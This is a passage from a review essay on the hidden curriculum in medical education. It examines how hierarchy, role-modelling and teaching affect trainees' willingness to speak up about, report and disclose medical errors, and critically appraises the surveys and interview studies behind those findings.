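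Distress was less uniform in a larger collection of student writing. *Moral distress in medical student reflective writing* examined 802 essays by third-year students and found moral distress in 274 of them, or 34 per cent. The most common theme in these essays was the student's own role in the hierarchy. Medical errors and ethical disagreements with a supervisor also came up more often in them than would be expected by chance. The students who wrote the other essays may also have been distressed, but chosen another subject or preferred not to confide in whoever would read the essay.

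### When silence in an operating room is sensible

For *To speak or not to speak*, Brommelsiek and colleagues (2024) conducted 37 interviews about medical students speaking or staying silent in the operating room. Students decided whether to speak by judging whether the room was a safe place to learn. They spoke more readily if they had prepared for the case, had chatted informally with the team and could recognise the critical moments of an operation. They remained torn about how speaking would affect their evaluations.

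Much of the talk discussed here is ordinary participation, such as asking a question about anatomy. A student who saves that question until the surgeon has finished tying off an artery is behaving well, and an observer would be wrong to infer fear from her silence. The safety concern is whether she would interrupt at that same moment if she saw a swab left in the wound. Interviews about speaking in general can't show whether she would, and a student who has learned not to disturb surgeons at critical moments may find it hard to make an exception.

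*Barriers and Facilitators to Surgical Trainee Psychological Safety* (Chen, Pradarelli, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 residents and other surgical trainees at nine American teaching hospitals in early 2024. The trainees wanted to ask more questions but feared the judgment of faculty, and they described public shaming similar to what Lempp and Seale's students had described twenty years earlier. They also blamed understaffing and a lack of resources. An exhausted attending with two patients waiting may cut a resident short without having any view on whether residents should speak, and a campaign to change attitudes would do little to prevent that.

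The same trainees also described seniors who made it easier to speak up. Some faculty and chief residents did this deliberately, and trainees found it more normal to share mistakes when these seniors acknowledged their own shortcomings. Trust sometimes came from moments that could have destroyed it. A resident who expects an attending to turn on her, and finds that he doesn't, learns something about him that an orientation lecture couldn't have taught her. Chen and colleagues chose participants with a range of experience, so their sample can show what kinds of obstacles surgical trainees face but not how common each one is.

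### Across countries and departments

Studies have found hierarchy in countries with very different health systems. Gardeshi, Amini and Nabeiei (2018), in *The perception of hidden curriculum among undergraduate medical students*, interviewed students in Shiraz, Iran, and identified four themes, including hierarchy and role-modelling. This agrees with British and American work, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who have read the same literature tend to ask about the same things and describe the answers in the same terms.

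Denmark is a better comparison for judging whether rank alone makes errors hard to discuss, because its medical hierarchy is relatively flat and staff have been able to report adverse events anonymously since 2003. For *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care*, Malling, Skipper and colleagues (2025) held seven online focus groups with 22 Danish residents from 11 specialties. Many described a profession that did not tolerate errors and discussed them in private. One recalled a patient who nearly died in a second suicide attempt, on the ward, because nobody had acted on the fact that the patient should not be alone. The staff gossiped about it, but the resident could not remember any official discussion. Like Liao, several residents said they usually did not hear how an incident had ended.

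But departments differed sharply. In some, errors were close to taboo. In one resident's practice, adverse events were a fixed item at the monthly staff meeting, and another resident said the best places to work were those where it was acceptable to make errors. Feedback on reported events varied too. One resident had received a monthly list of the events and what had been done about them, while another said that feedback was rare and the chance to learn was lost. All the departments were in one small country with one reporting system, so national culture can't explain the differences.

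These residents had also had little formal teaching for a department to undo. They mostly remembered hearing about complaints law and the reporting system, and one could not recall any formal instruction on handling errors. Some learned from seniors what the courses had left out. A resident who had made a treatment error did not know how to tell the patient and asked an older colleague for help. The colleague offered to do it himself. The resident stood in the corner, "like a little naughty schoolboy", while the colleague told the patient plainly that a mistake had been made and that they were sorry. The resident said he had learned a lot from it. He had been taught informally what a disclosure course is supposed to teach. In *Learning Through Experience*, residents interviewed about disclosure credited both workshops and role-modelling, which suggests that the two can work together.

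Zhou and colleagues offer a still untested account of psychiatry training in China. They suggest that a trainee may worry about losing face in front of a supervisor, as well as about punishment, so support from friends would not be enough for her to admit uncertainty. They also warn against treating medicine in China as uniform, since generations and institutions differ. They cite a national survey in which only 47 per cent of 3,783 psychiatrists and psychiatry residents said they would choose the specialty again, but acknowledge that this doesn't show that anyone was suppressing their feelings. They call for interviews about what trainees disclose and how supervisors respond, and for studies that follow trainees over time.

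Witnesses can interpret the same behaviour differently. *Hidden Curriculum in Silence* (Sai, 2026), a personal essay from a medical institute in New Delhi, describes a night when a senior resident missed a faint sign of a heart attack on a patient's heart tracing. The patient had the heart attack in the morning. Nobody said much, the ward slowed down and staff checked the charts twice. Sai took this silence for accountability, whereas Liao, after two weeks in which nobody mentioned the torn cord, concluded that a team that does not talk openly is prone to more errors. Each may be right about his own ward. To find out, someone would have to return months later and see whether the staff in New Delhi were still checking the charts twice, and whether residents in Liao's hospital had begun asking students if they had ever removed a placenta.

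## Surveys of what trainees see and say they would do

Liao's ward and Sai's may both have been unusual. To find out how common silence is, researchers have to ask the same questions of a whole year group or hospital, including people with no complaints. Bowman, Neeman and Sehgal (2013), in *Enculturation of Unsafe Attitudes and Behaviors*, did this with 170 fourth-year students at the University of California, San Francisco. They adapted an American government questionnaire on hospital safety culture and asked the students about their third-year clerkship in internal medicine or surgery.

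Becker's Hospital Review reports that of the 121 students who answered (a 71 per cent response rate), 56 per cent said they would not speak up if they saw a possible adverse event (harm caused by care). Fifty-five per cent were afraid to ask questions when something seemed wrong, and 48 per cent felt that mistakes were held against them. Yet the students gave teamwork one of their highest ratings, and Bowman and colleagues found that they generally thought their supervision was adequate. This fits Edmondson's warning that people can find it hard to disagree even in a close-knit group.

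Between 40 and 69 per cent of the year would have stayed silent, depending on whether all or none of the 49 students who did not answer would have spoken up. Even the lower figure is a large share. Swamy, Badke and Suguness (2016), in *Student perceptions of clinical quality and safety*, likewise found that a significant proportion of students were uncomfortable approaching superiors about safety. Swamy told Ready (2016), in *Why Physician Trainees Don't Report Possible Medical Errors*, that a medical student is like a fly on the wall, with no responsibility for the care but many hours to observe it. When students are afraid to speak up, a hospital therefore loses reports from some of the people best placed to notice safety problems.

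### Reporting to the hospital and telling the patient

The San Francisco questions were mostly about speaking up. *Undergraduate medical students' perceptions and intentions regarding patient safety during clinical clerkship* also covers reporting and disclosure. In 2015, its researchers interviewed 194 of 211 third-year students at three Korean medical schools, a response rate of 92 per cent. They adapted their questions from *Assessing medical students' perceptions of patient safety* (2014), which had tested the original questions on graduating students at three American schools.

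Fifty-seven per cent of the Korean students said colleagues had encouraged them to report safety concerns, but only 10 per cent said the same about disclosing errors to patients or families. A survey that asked only about reporting would have made these wards look fairly open.

The students' answers suggest that they had not simply adopted their colleagues' reticence about disclosing errors. Seventy-four per cent thought disclosure was an important part of safety, and half intended to encourage their own colleagues to tell patients about errors that had affected their care. Only 18 per cent said they had received any training in how to disclose an error, so if students later fail to do it, the cause may be lack of training rather than what they saw on the ward.

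They were less sure about disclosing a teammate's error. Forty-one per cent disagreed with the statement that they would keep a team member's error to themselves. The other 59 per cent included people who gave a neutral answer, so not all of them planned to hide the error.

Students who thought their wards were more open about errors were also more likely to say they would encourage disclosure (correlation 0.42). This is consistent with trainees adopting the norms around them, but each student gave both answers in the same interview, and students who care about disclosure may remember more examples of it.

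### Whom trainees would challenge

*Same behavior, different provider* isolates the effect of rank by comparing how students would respond to the same behaviour in a physician, a nurse and a fellow student. In May and June 2016, 159 medical students at the University of California, Irvine, rated how likely they would be to approach each offender directly, and how likely they would be to report them, for poor hand hygiene, intoxication at work and disrespect of patients. They were most willing to approach a classmate, then a nurse, then a doctor. Of the three behaviours, they were most willing to report intoxication, whoever was intoxicated.

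If students had learned on the ward that hand washing doesn't matter, they would have no reason to correct a classmate but not a doctor. Fear therefore explains the differences better than imitation does. Fear of the grader alone doesn't explain them, because students were also more hesitant with nurses than with each other, and nurses have much less say over a student's career than doctors do. Familiarity may explain some of the difference between nurses and classmates, since it is easier to tell a friend to wash his hands.

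In a larger survey, researchers put similar questions to interns (first-year residents) and other residents at six American academic medical centres. They emailed 1,800 trainees in 2013 and 2014, and 837 (47 per cent) completed the questionnaire. The researchers distinguished ordinary safety breaches, such as a poor handover or a lapse in sterile technique, from unprofessional behaviour, such as insulting people, falsifying documents or covering up an error.

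| | Safety breach | Unprofessional behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it at least once in the latest month on a ward | 49% | 75% |
| Discussed it with the person involved, among those who saw it | 71% | 46% |
| Found it difficult to speak up about it in their clinical area | 16% | 38% |
| Said colleagues encouraged them to speak up about it | 65% | 36% |
| Expected speaking up to lead to meaningful change | 60% | 40% |
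| Would probably speak up to an attending in an imagined case | 64% | 9% |
| The same, among those who saw high potential for harm in both cases | 71% | 20% |

Each vignette described a threat to a patient and asked how likely the resident would be to speak up if the person responsible were a nurse, an intern, a resident or an attending. In both vignettes, fewer residents said they would challenge an attending than anyone else. The 9 per cent figure is for an attending who was not paying attention. It includes only residents who were "very" or "completely" likely to speak up, because the researchers classed "moderately likely" as reticence. By the same rule, though, 64 per cent would speak up about the safety breach.

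Residents seem willing to tell an attending that he has contaminated a sterile field, which could happen to anyone, but telling him that he isn't paying attention is closer to criticising his character. The difference matters because critics of the hidden curriculum worry most about concealed errors, and concealing an error counts as unprofessional behaviour in the researchers' classification. But that category also includes ordinary rudeness, so the survey doesn't show how many residents would challenge a cover-up.

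When asked what would help them speak up, residents most often chose evidence that speaking up leads to change, ahead of communication training and protection from retaliation. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to raising h, the chance that the senior heeds the warning. Most discussion of the hidden curriculum focuses instead on the punishment for speaking up.

The same researchers found that residents who said they had received formal safety training were no more likely to speak up in either case. This is weak evidence that the workplace overrides the classroom, because the researchers asked only whether a resident had received training during residency, and a yes could mean an hour's lecture or a serious course.

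Residents who rated teamwork in their workplace positively had 1.9 times the odds of speaking up about the ordinary breach (99 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.7). Here too, the residents reported both measures themselves, and a confident resident may rate both her team and her own willingness to speak up highly. The analysis also treated each resident's four answers, one for each rank, as separate cases, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the results look more precise than they were.

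### Are surgeons worse?

Martinez and Lehmann (2013), in *The "hidden curriculum" and residents' attitudes about medical error disclosure*, tested surgery's reputation for harshness by surveying residents at two large academic medical centres. Of 435 residents, 253 responded (58 per cent), 66 of them in surgery and 187 in other specialties. Thirty-nine per cent of the surgical residents had sometimes or often seen a colleague treated harshly for an error (for example, humiliated or verbally abused), compared with 20 per cent of the others (odds ratio 2.6).

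Surgical residents were also more likely to believe that others would treat them harshly if they acknowledged an error (35 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of other residents). Eleven per cent felt they had to compromise their own values when dealing with errors, against 2 per cent, though the 11 per cent was only seven of 66 people. Even so, 70 per cent of surgical residents felt free to raise concerns about errors with their team, compared with 83 per cent of other residents.

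In the survey of six centres, surgical residents were more likely than others to say they would speak up in both imagined cases. In a Boston survey, described below, surgical residents also rated their programme's attitude to errors more favourably than medical residents did. However, Durani and colleagues found that surgical trainees were more inclined than medical trainees to regard errors as a sign of incompetence, and to think that patients need to hear only about errors that harmed them.

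Surgery may both punish errors and talk about them, much as Bosk described, which would make these results less contradictory than they look. Surgical departments have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors review deaths and complications in front of their colleagues. American accreditation rules required surgical programmes to discuss all of these cases weekly but had no similar requirement for internal medicine. A surgical resident may see more humiliation than an internal medicine resident and also hear far more frank discussion of mistakes. How surgery compares would then depend on whether a questionnaire measures humiliation or discussion.

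### The worst mistake a resident had made

Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, so it helps that one survey asked residents what they had already done. *Factors associated with disclosure of medical errors by housestaff* (Kronman, Paasche-Orlow and Orlander, 2012) surveyed medical and surgical residents at Boston Medical Center in 2005, asking them to describe their worst error and what they did about it. The researchers, who were attendings, took unusual care to protect the residents. They left the building after explaining the survey, and residents returned their answers in sealed envelopes. Those who declined returned blank forms the same way and received the same ten dollars. Of 109 residents, 99 returned the survey, and 97 described an error.

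Of the 97 residents, 17 had told the patient or family about the error, 30 had apologised, and five had done both. Most of those who apologised had therefore not revealed that there had been a mistake, and a grieving family could easily take such an apology for ordinary sympathy. Thirteen residents said that the patient had died, and three of them had disclosed the error. An attending may have told some of the other families. Three residents in the whole survey (3 per cent) reported the plainest form of a contrary norm, in which their attending had told them not to discuss the error with the patient.

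Kronman and colleagues also asked the residents about their surroundings, using some questions from Edmondson's measure of psychological safety. Residents who gave higher ratings to their team, residency programme and hospital management combined were more likely to have disclosed (p = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce an association this strong about four times in a hundred). The association with psychological safety in the team was slightly weaker (p = 0.07), and the ratings of management had no clear relationship with disclosure. Apologies were associated with the ratings of the programme and of management, but not with psychological safety.

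With only 17 disclosures, a change in two or three answers could have altered these results. The timing is a bigger problem, because most of the errors dated from the resident's first year of training, while the questions about climate concerned the present. Residents change teams often, so a third-year resident may have been rating a team she joined long after the error. A resident who got a kind response when she disclosed an error might also think better of her hospital, so disclosure could have shaped views of the climate rather than the reverse.

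### Does willingness fall with time on the wards?

If hospitals teach trainees to keep quiet, senior students should be less willing to report errors than juniors. Tocco Tussardi, Benoni and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Safety in the Eyes of Aspiring Healthcare Professionals*, reviewed 31 surveys of 10,771 students and junior staff in medicine and other health professions. Sixteen of the surveys compared people at different stages of training:

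- Five found better attitudes among more advanced trainees.
- Three found better attitudes among less advanced ones.
- Three had mixed results.
- Five found no significant association.

This count gives a survey of 60 people the same weight as one of 2,000, and it combines views on teamwork with views on reporting. Still, it offers little support for a general decline. Tocco Tussardi and colleagues even conclude that more senior trainees tended to have more positive attitudes, though five surveys out of sixteen seem weak support for that.

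In the review by Tocco Tussardi and colleagues, the best evidence for a decline is a survey by Kiesewetter and colleagues, in which final-year medical students were significantly less confident about reporting errors than students in the first five years. The reviewers suggest the hidden curriculum as a possible cause. By contrast, *Attitudes Toward Patient Safety among Medical Students in Malaysia* found that third-year students, who were already on clinical postings, did better on most dimensions.

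Some claims of decline rest on very little evidence. For *Medical Students' Insights Towards Patient Safety*, Alshahrani, Alswaidan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 301 students in Riyadh, with a response rate of 86 per cent. They write in their discussion that students become less willing to report errors as they advance, and suggest fear of speaking up in a hierarchy as the reason. They report differences by sex and age, but no test of whether reporting confidence differed between years of study.

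For a more recent comparison, *Patient Safety ‘Through Undergraduate Medical Students' Eyes’* (2025), Pappa, Xymitidis and colleagues invited all the medical students at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki in Greece to take part in the winter of 2023–24, and 638 (32 per cent) did. Of these, 51 per cent reported fear of a blame culture. The table shows average agreement with several statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, for students in the three mainly preclinical years and the three clinical years.

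| Statement | Preclinical | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| Telling others about an error I made would be easy | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| I am confident about speaking to someone who shows a lack of concern for a patient's safety | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Filling in reporting forms will help to improve patient safety | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Being open about my mistakes will be acceptable where I work | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Healthcare staff receive training in patient safety | 3.4 | 3.1 |

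Only the last difference was statistically significant. Clinical students also rated their education in quality and safety much lower, at 4.1 out of 10 against 6.6. They seem to have become disillusioned with what the school and the hospitals teach about safety, without becoming noticeably more reluctant to speak or report. Nearly half of the students believed they had witnessed an error during training, and their overall scores did not differ significantly from the other students'. But Greek schools do not teach patient safety systematically, so, as in Denmark, there was little earlier teaching for experience on the wards to undo.

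Canadian results show how hard such differences are to interpret. For *Self-reported patient safety competence among Canadian medical students and postgraduate trainees* (2015), Doyle, VanDenKerkhof and colleagues surveyed trainees in January 2012, and 255 of 406 medical students (63 per cent) and 141 of 436 postgraduates (32 per cent) replied. Final-year students were less confident about the sociocultural side of safety, which includes teamwork and safety culture. Doyle and colleagues suggest that clinical culture may have damaged the students' sense of competence, or that the students may have formed a clearer idea of what they did not know. In the second case, falling confidence would be a sign of learning, since first-year students who are sure they could correct a surgeon have probably never tried to.

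### Why comparing year groups cannot settle it

All of these comparisons are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned different people at different stages on one occasion. Suppose a school introduced a safety course for first-years three years ago, and 80 per cent of the students who took it would report an error, compared with 60 per cent of the older students who missed it. Even if no student ever changed their mind, a survey of the whole school would show willingness falling from 80 per cent in the early years to 60 per cent in the clinical years. The wards would seem to be undoing the course, even though the drop came from the course making younger students more willing to report.

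Comparing students in different years can also hide a decline in willingness to report. If today's senior students started out unusually willing, time on the wards could have made them much less so and still left them level with the juniors. Different years also answer surveys at different rates. Only 26 of the 638 Greek respondents were in their sixth and final year, and those few may be the students who care most about safety.

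Tocco Tussardi and colleagues call for studies that follow the same students through their training. Even then, a change might come from growing older or from new teaching, so comparing them with students at other hospitals would help.

*The institutional impact after enacting student solutions to decrease barriers* surveyed the same classes at one medical school in two successive years, before and after the school acted on students' proposals for making unprofessional behaviour easier to report. The share of students who trusted the administration to protect them from reprisals rose from 29 to 58 per cent in the class of 2016 and from 27 to 50 per cent in the class of 2017. Evidently, another year of training doesn't have to make students more cynical. However, fewer than half of the students invited in the second year took part, they were not necessarily the same ones as before, and there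 was no second school for comparison. Trusting the administration also doesn't mean that a student will file a report.

Canada may soon have better data, because its medical schools now survey students on entry, before clerkship and at graduation. The association of Canadian medical faculties said in its report on the class of 2025 that a report on whole cohorts was in development (AFMC, 2025). The data's usefulness for studying the hidden curriculum will depend on whether the surveys ask the same questions about safety at each stage.

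### How far to believe the answers

Low response rates limit what most of these surveys can establish. About two-thirds of the students in Thessaloniki did not take part, so the share of the whole school who feared blame could in principle be anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent. The true share is probably much closer to the reported 51 per cent, but the survey cannot confirm this.

National questionnaires have better coverage. AAMC's *2016 GQ All Schools Summary Report* (2016) covers 15,232 graduates of American medical schools, or 80.5 per cent of that year's total. AAMC published the national results for 2026 on July 31. According to AAMC's *Graduation Questionnaire (GQ)* page, the topics include clinical experiences, readiness for residency and negative behaviours students experienced. The questionnaire is therefore more useful for tracking how teachers treat students than for finding out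 which students would question a dose.

Trainees in the global south also fear retaliation. *Health professions education and unprofessional behaviour in the global south*, a review from December 2025, includes studies in which more than 90 per cent of students who experienced bullying or mistreatment did not report it. In one group of mistreated residents, only 16 per cent made a formal report and 53 per cent feared for their careers. These trainees were themselves the victims, though, and a trainee who won't report her own mistreatment might still speak up for a patient about to get the wrong drug.

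*Patient Safety Competencies, Clinical Learning Environment and Unfinished Care* (2026) surveyed nursing students in several countries with the same questionnaire as Doyle and colleagues, but analysed only the core competencies, not the section on comfort in speaking up.

Trainees' answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from what they would do in practice. A resident reading a vignette at her desk isn't tired, nobody is glaring at her, and the researchers have already pointed out the danger. The survey of six centres cites research in which people's answers to vignettes were often close to what they did in practice, but its researchers accept that a vignette can't reproduce everything that affects a decision to speak up. Health workers say they wash their hands more often than observers see them do it, and trainees may similarly overstate how readily they would speak up.

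Like Jackson's pupils, trainees know which answer their teachers approve of. This should make them overstate their willingness to speak up, so the finding that 56 per cent of San Francisco students admitted they would not is somewhat more credible. The Korean students answered face to face, which makes it even harder to admit that one would hide a colleague's mistake. Favourable answers are more doubtful, because a final-year student who has learned to give the right answer in examinations may score higher than a first-year without being any more likely to report an error.

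Good attitudes can also be sincere and still make little difference to behaviour. Wetzel, Dow and Mazmanian (2012), in *Patient safety attitudes and behaviors of graduating medical students*, found that most students recognised errors and held attitudes that supported patient safety, but rarely reported the errors. Wetzel and colleagues attributed this to traditional authority gradients, the differences in rank that make juniors hesitate to correct seniors. If they are right, students could score very well on an attitude questionnaire and still stay silent about errors on the ward.

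## Studies that measure teaching and the workplace together

To compare teaching with the workplace, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Martinez, Hickson and colleagues (2014), in *Role-Modeling and Medical Error Disclosure*, did this by sending an anonymous questionnaire to 1,187 students at seven American medical schools and 435 residents at two academic medical centres. They asked the trainees what training they had received in responding to errors, how often they had seen good and bad responses, what they thought about disclosure, and what they had done about errors themselves. Of those surveyed, 884 (55 per cent) replied.

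The residents are probably the same ones Martinez and Lehmann wrote about separately, since the number and setting match. If so, about 630 of the 884 were students, and the earlier paper's results on surgeons are not independent of the results here.

### Training compared with example

Training had the largest effect on attitudes to disclosure, with a standardised effect of +0.32, against +0.26 for positive role-modelling and −0.26 for negative role-modelling. Training and role-modelling have no common unit, so researchers rescale each by its standard deviation, which measures how widely people's values spread around the average. Suppose trainees' attitudes to disclosure average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A trainee with one standard deviation more training than average would score 3.2 points higher than an otherwise similar trainee with average training. One standard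 deviation more exposure to negative role-modelling would lower her score by 2.6 points. With both, she would score 60.6, almost the same as a trainee with an average amount of each.

For attitudes at least, these results don't support the claim that the workplace has more influence than teaching, but they don't show that teaching has more influence either. In a survey of this size, a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance. A standardised effect also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. If nearly every trainee had watched seniors avoid a family's questions, exposure to bad examples would hardly vary, and the analysis would find only a small effect however much damage this did. Training may have varied more, because some schools teach disclosure and others barely mention it.

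As in the earlier surveys, the trainees supplied all the answers themselves. Those who care about honesty with patients may remember their training better, which would exaggerate its effect. They may also notice evasive seniors more, which would make bad examples look less harmful than they are.

An average effect of training can hide wards where training has no effect. The table uses invented figures for the share of trainees who would tell a patient about an error.

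| | Open ward | Secretive ward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 30% |
| Training, if the two influences simply add up | 70% | 50% |
| Training, if a secretive ward cancels it | 70% | 30% |

If the effects of training and the ward simply add together, training raises disclosure by 20 points on every ward. If secretive wards cancel the effect of training, and half the wards are secretive, the average gain is 10 points. A single estimate for all trainees would be positive in both cases, so a standardised effect of +0.32 is compatible with either. To find out whether secretive wards cancel the effect of training, a researcher would have to estimate it separately for trainees who had seen many bad examples and for those who had seen few.

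Martinez and colleagues also asked trainees about their own conduct. Trainees with more exposure to negative role-modelling had higher odds of having been less than transparent about a harmful error (odds ratio 1.37, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.64). If one trainee in five would otherwise have been less than transparent, an odds ratio of 1.37 would raise that to about one in four. That is a meaningful difference, though trainees who have hidden an error also have a reason to remember seniors who did the same.

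The abstract of *Role-modeling and medical error disclosure* gives no corresponding figure for training, so it doesn't support the claim that negative role models affect trainees' behavior more than training does. Its conclusion states that negative role models may be a significant impediment to disclosure but omits that training had the largest effect on attitudes, so someone who read only the conclusion would be more pessimistic about teaching than the results justify.

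### Two universities, one set of hospitals

*Undergraduate medical students’ attitudes towards medical errors and patient safety* reports questionnaire responses from 338 of the 523 clinical students at the Gaza Strip's two medical schools. The schools shared hospitals and teachers, but only one had a safety course.

The students who had taken the safety course scored higher on three of ten topics. They were more inclined to accept that errors are inevitable, less inclined to see them as a sign of incompetence, and more confident about reporting them. The course included a module on learning from errors, so one would expect it to make a difference on these topics. But the gap on the first two was only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the two schools' overall scores were almost identical (4.8 and 4.7).

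The gap in reporting confidence looks bigger, at 5.1 against 4.5, but the published figures can't all be right. The researchers give an average of 4.3 for all the students together, but a combined average must fall between the averages of the two groups. The result most relevant to error reporting is therefore the least reliable of the three, and the study is weaker evidence for classroom teaching than its headline finding suggests.

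It is also weak evidence for the hidden curriculum. The students with the course rated their safety training at 4.5, against 4.4 at the other school, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the training limited. If students barely noticed that they were getting more teaching than students at the other school, the similarity between the schools doesn't show whether experience on the wards would undo the effects of a more substantial course.

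The researchers nevertheless attribute the similarity to the hidden curriculum. They point out that the students' views resembled those of doctors and nurses in earlier surveys in Gaza. Like the staff, the students were positive about teamwork and nearly neutral about reporting errors. However, students and staff also grew up in the same society, where, according to the researchers, people may regard admitting uncertainty as a weakness. The students may have held these views before their clinical training began. The researchers could not check this because they left out students in the first three years, who have no clinical experience.

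Two other results count against the idea that the wards were changing the students' views. Views did not differ significantly between the fourth, fifth and sixth years. Longer exposure should have brought students closer to the staff, unless the change was complete within months. Students also strongly supported teaching safety in medical school, whereas doctors in the earlier survey had given that subject their lowest scores.

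The researchers in effect attribute similarities between the two schools to the wards and differences to the classroom. Both explanations may be correct, but with that interpretation, no result could have counted against the hidden curriculum.

The researchers also asked students what they had done about errors. Of the 38 who said they had made an error, 24 had told a supervisor. Of the 130 who had seen a colleague make one, 37 had told a supervisor. The hospitals had no incident reporting system, so telling a supervisor was the obvious alternative. These students were evidently more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, which resembles what Bosk saw among surgeons. A breakdown of these answers by university would have tested the course better than any of the attitude scores, but the researchers did not publish one.

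### Following students out of the classroom

In *Changing and sustaining medical students' knowledge, skills, and attitudes about patient safety*, Madigosky, Headrick and colleagues (2006) tested whether the effects of a course on safety and medical fallibility last. They questioned second-year students at the University of Missouri-Columbia before the course, just after it, and a year later. Fifty-three of the 92 students answered all three times. Their answers to eight items and their overall knowledge score improved after the course, and seven of these nine improvements lasted a year. Answers to seven other items did not change, and answers to five more worsened at some stage.

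Students at most American schools would have reached the wards by the last questionnaire, so most of their gains from the course seem to have survived their first clinical work. The two lost gains and the five unwelcome changes might reflect a hidden curriculum, but people also forget what they learn in courses. Forgetting should affect neutral facts, such as the definition of a near miss, about as much as views on openness, whereas working on a secretive ward should change only the views. Madigosky and colleagues wrote that the extent to which the hidden curriculum had reversed the gains was "unknown".

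The students' behaviour was less encouraging. Of the 72 who answered questions about it, 76 per cent had seen an error. Among those who had, 71 per cent told other students, 56 per cent told a resident and 46 per cent told a faculty member. Only 7 per cent (four or five people) reported an error through the hospital's electronic system.

Students were less likely to tell people with more power over them, which fear could explain. But students also spend more time with one another than with attendings, and a student who had told the resident might reasonably have left it to the resident to tell others. Forty-six per cent of students told a member of the faculty, but Madigosky and colleagues had no untaught students for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course made students more or less likely to do so.

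Missouri later added two training sessions to the third-year clerkship. *Effectiveness of patient safety training in equipping medical students* (2010) compares the students who took them with earlier students who had not, and matches the hazards they noticed with reports hospital staff filed at the time. The students became more comfortable analysing incidents and more committed to reporting them. However, Mohsin, Ibrahim and Levine (2019) write in *Teaching medical students to recognise and report errors* that the evaluation contained no results on whether the students reported more in practice.

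Mohsin and colleagues tried to fill that gap at Wayne State University in Detroit. Third-year students attended a four-hour workshop during an eight-week clerkship in internal medicine. They watched an episode of the hospital drama *Grey's Anatomy* in which a series of errors ends in a patient's death, and then analysed what had gone wrong. Each student also had to describe on the course website an error they had seen during the clerkship.

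All 282 students submitted a report. Students classed 64 per cent of the 278 complete reports as near misses and 36 per cent as events that had harmed a patient. Doctors trained in safety checked the reports and rejected only five. The students could recognise an error, but when Mohsin and colleagues surveyed them at the end of the year, only 18 per cent of the 243 who replied said they had ever filed a formal report with a hospital.

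The figure had been 8.5 per cent before the workshop, and Mohsin and colleagues present the difference as a doubling. The timing of the questionnaires could explain all of that difference. Students took the clerkship at different points in the year and answered the first questionnaire a few weeks into the clerkship, which was on average a little less than halfway through the year. They answered the second after the year had ended. Both times they were asked whether they had *ever* filed a report, so students who had filed one before the first questionnaire still counted in the second. If students had filed reports at a steady rate from the first week of the year, the share would have roughly doubled without any workshop.

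Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the rise to their teaching, and that they did not ask whether students filed their reports before or after the workshop. A comparison group of students, randomly assigned to take the workshop later, would have shown whether the teaching caused the rise. Researchers have run such randomised trials of speaking-up training.

The hidden curriculum could explain the low rate of formal reporting. In the studies that Mohsin and his co-authors cite, doctors filed only 2 to 23 per cent of reports, and nurses filed most of the rest. A student who never sees a doctor open the reporting system may conclude that doctors don't use it. But the students also said that not knowing how to file a report at each hospital was an obstacle. The school has since given them instructions for every site and asked them to file their assignment as a formal report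 too. If that alone raises reporting, it would be hard to argue that the wards had taught the students not to report.

### When seniors and hospitals change

If the workplace is a strong influence, trainees should improve when it does. Wong and colleagues, in *Learning Through Experience*, could look for this in Toronto. In 2005 they had tested 42 internal medicine residents, who each read about a medical error and then disclosed it to an actor playing the patient. The residents often omitted important facts, did not explicitly apologise, and did not discuss how to prevent the error from recurring. Over the next few years, a national safety body published disclosure guidelines, local hospitals adopted open disclosure policies, and the university introduced a three-hour workshop in which residents practised disclosing errors.

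Wong and colleagues tested 49 residents from three specialties in 2012 and 53 internal medicine residents in 2013. The average rating from the actors was 4.4 out of 5 in 2012 and 4.1 in 2013, up from 3.5 in 2005. Some of the later residents faced a harder case than the 2005 case, so the true improvement may have been larger.

The workshop did not seem to be the cause. Of the 102 later residents, 67 had attended it, but attendance did not predict how well a resident did, and neither did earlier training of any kind or having disclosed an error before. Only the year of the test was associated with skill. The finding about attendance is more believable than most because the workshop was compulsory and residents generally missed it when they were on holiday or on call, so those who went were probably not just the keener ones.

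It is hard to tell from these results whether the culture of the hospitals or the teaching improved the residents. Half of the 2005 residents reported some formal training in disclosure, compared with 93 of the 102 later ones. When nearly everyone in the later groups has had training, a statistical analysis can hardly separate its effect from that of belonging to a later group. Residents who missed the workshop may have learned the same things at medical school or from colleagues who had gone. Several of the actors were also new, and they may have been more generous than the earlier ones.

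Wong and colleagues interviewed nine residents, all of whom had attended the workshop, but did not measure the hospitals' culture directly. The residents valued watching seniors disclose errors and planning the conversation with them beforehand. The researchers accept that residents who volunteer for an interview about disclosure may well have had better experiences than most. A role play measures whether a resident can disclose an error well when an examiner has told her to do it, so a resident could excel at it and still say nothing to a real patient.

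A school can also try to change the workplace by teaching the seniors. Etchegaray, Gallagher and colleagues (2017), in *Error Disclosure Training and Organizational Culture*, evaluated such an attempt at six institutions in the University of Texas System. At each one, consultants gave a lecture open to the whole institution and then spent six hours training 15 to 43 people, chosen by the leadership, who were supposed to coach their colleagues. The researchers surveyed all the clinical faculty in 2010, before the training, and again in 2013. The table shows the percentage who gave favourable answers about their workplace.

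| | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about minor errors | 33% | 52% |
| Openness about serious errors | 53% | 70% |
| Safety culture | 50% | 63% |
| Teamwork | 62% | 73% |
| Keeping the trust of patients and colleagues after disclosing an error | 58% | 56% |

Four of the five scores rose substantially. The exception was the score on whether doctors who disclose an error lose other people's trust in their competence. These faculty members, who were not being graded, seem to have been as concerned about their reputations in 2013 as in 2010. If their concern is justified, trainees have more reason to worry because their reputations are less established.

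The response rates make the improvements hard to trust. Only 9.9 per cent of the faculty answered in 2010, and 22 per cent answered in 2013, when the researchers paid respondents 20 or 40 dollars. The payment may have attracted people who would not have answered for free. The researchers also could not link individuals' answers across the two surveys, so the averages could have risen because different people answered, even if nobody's views changed.

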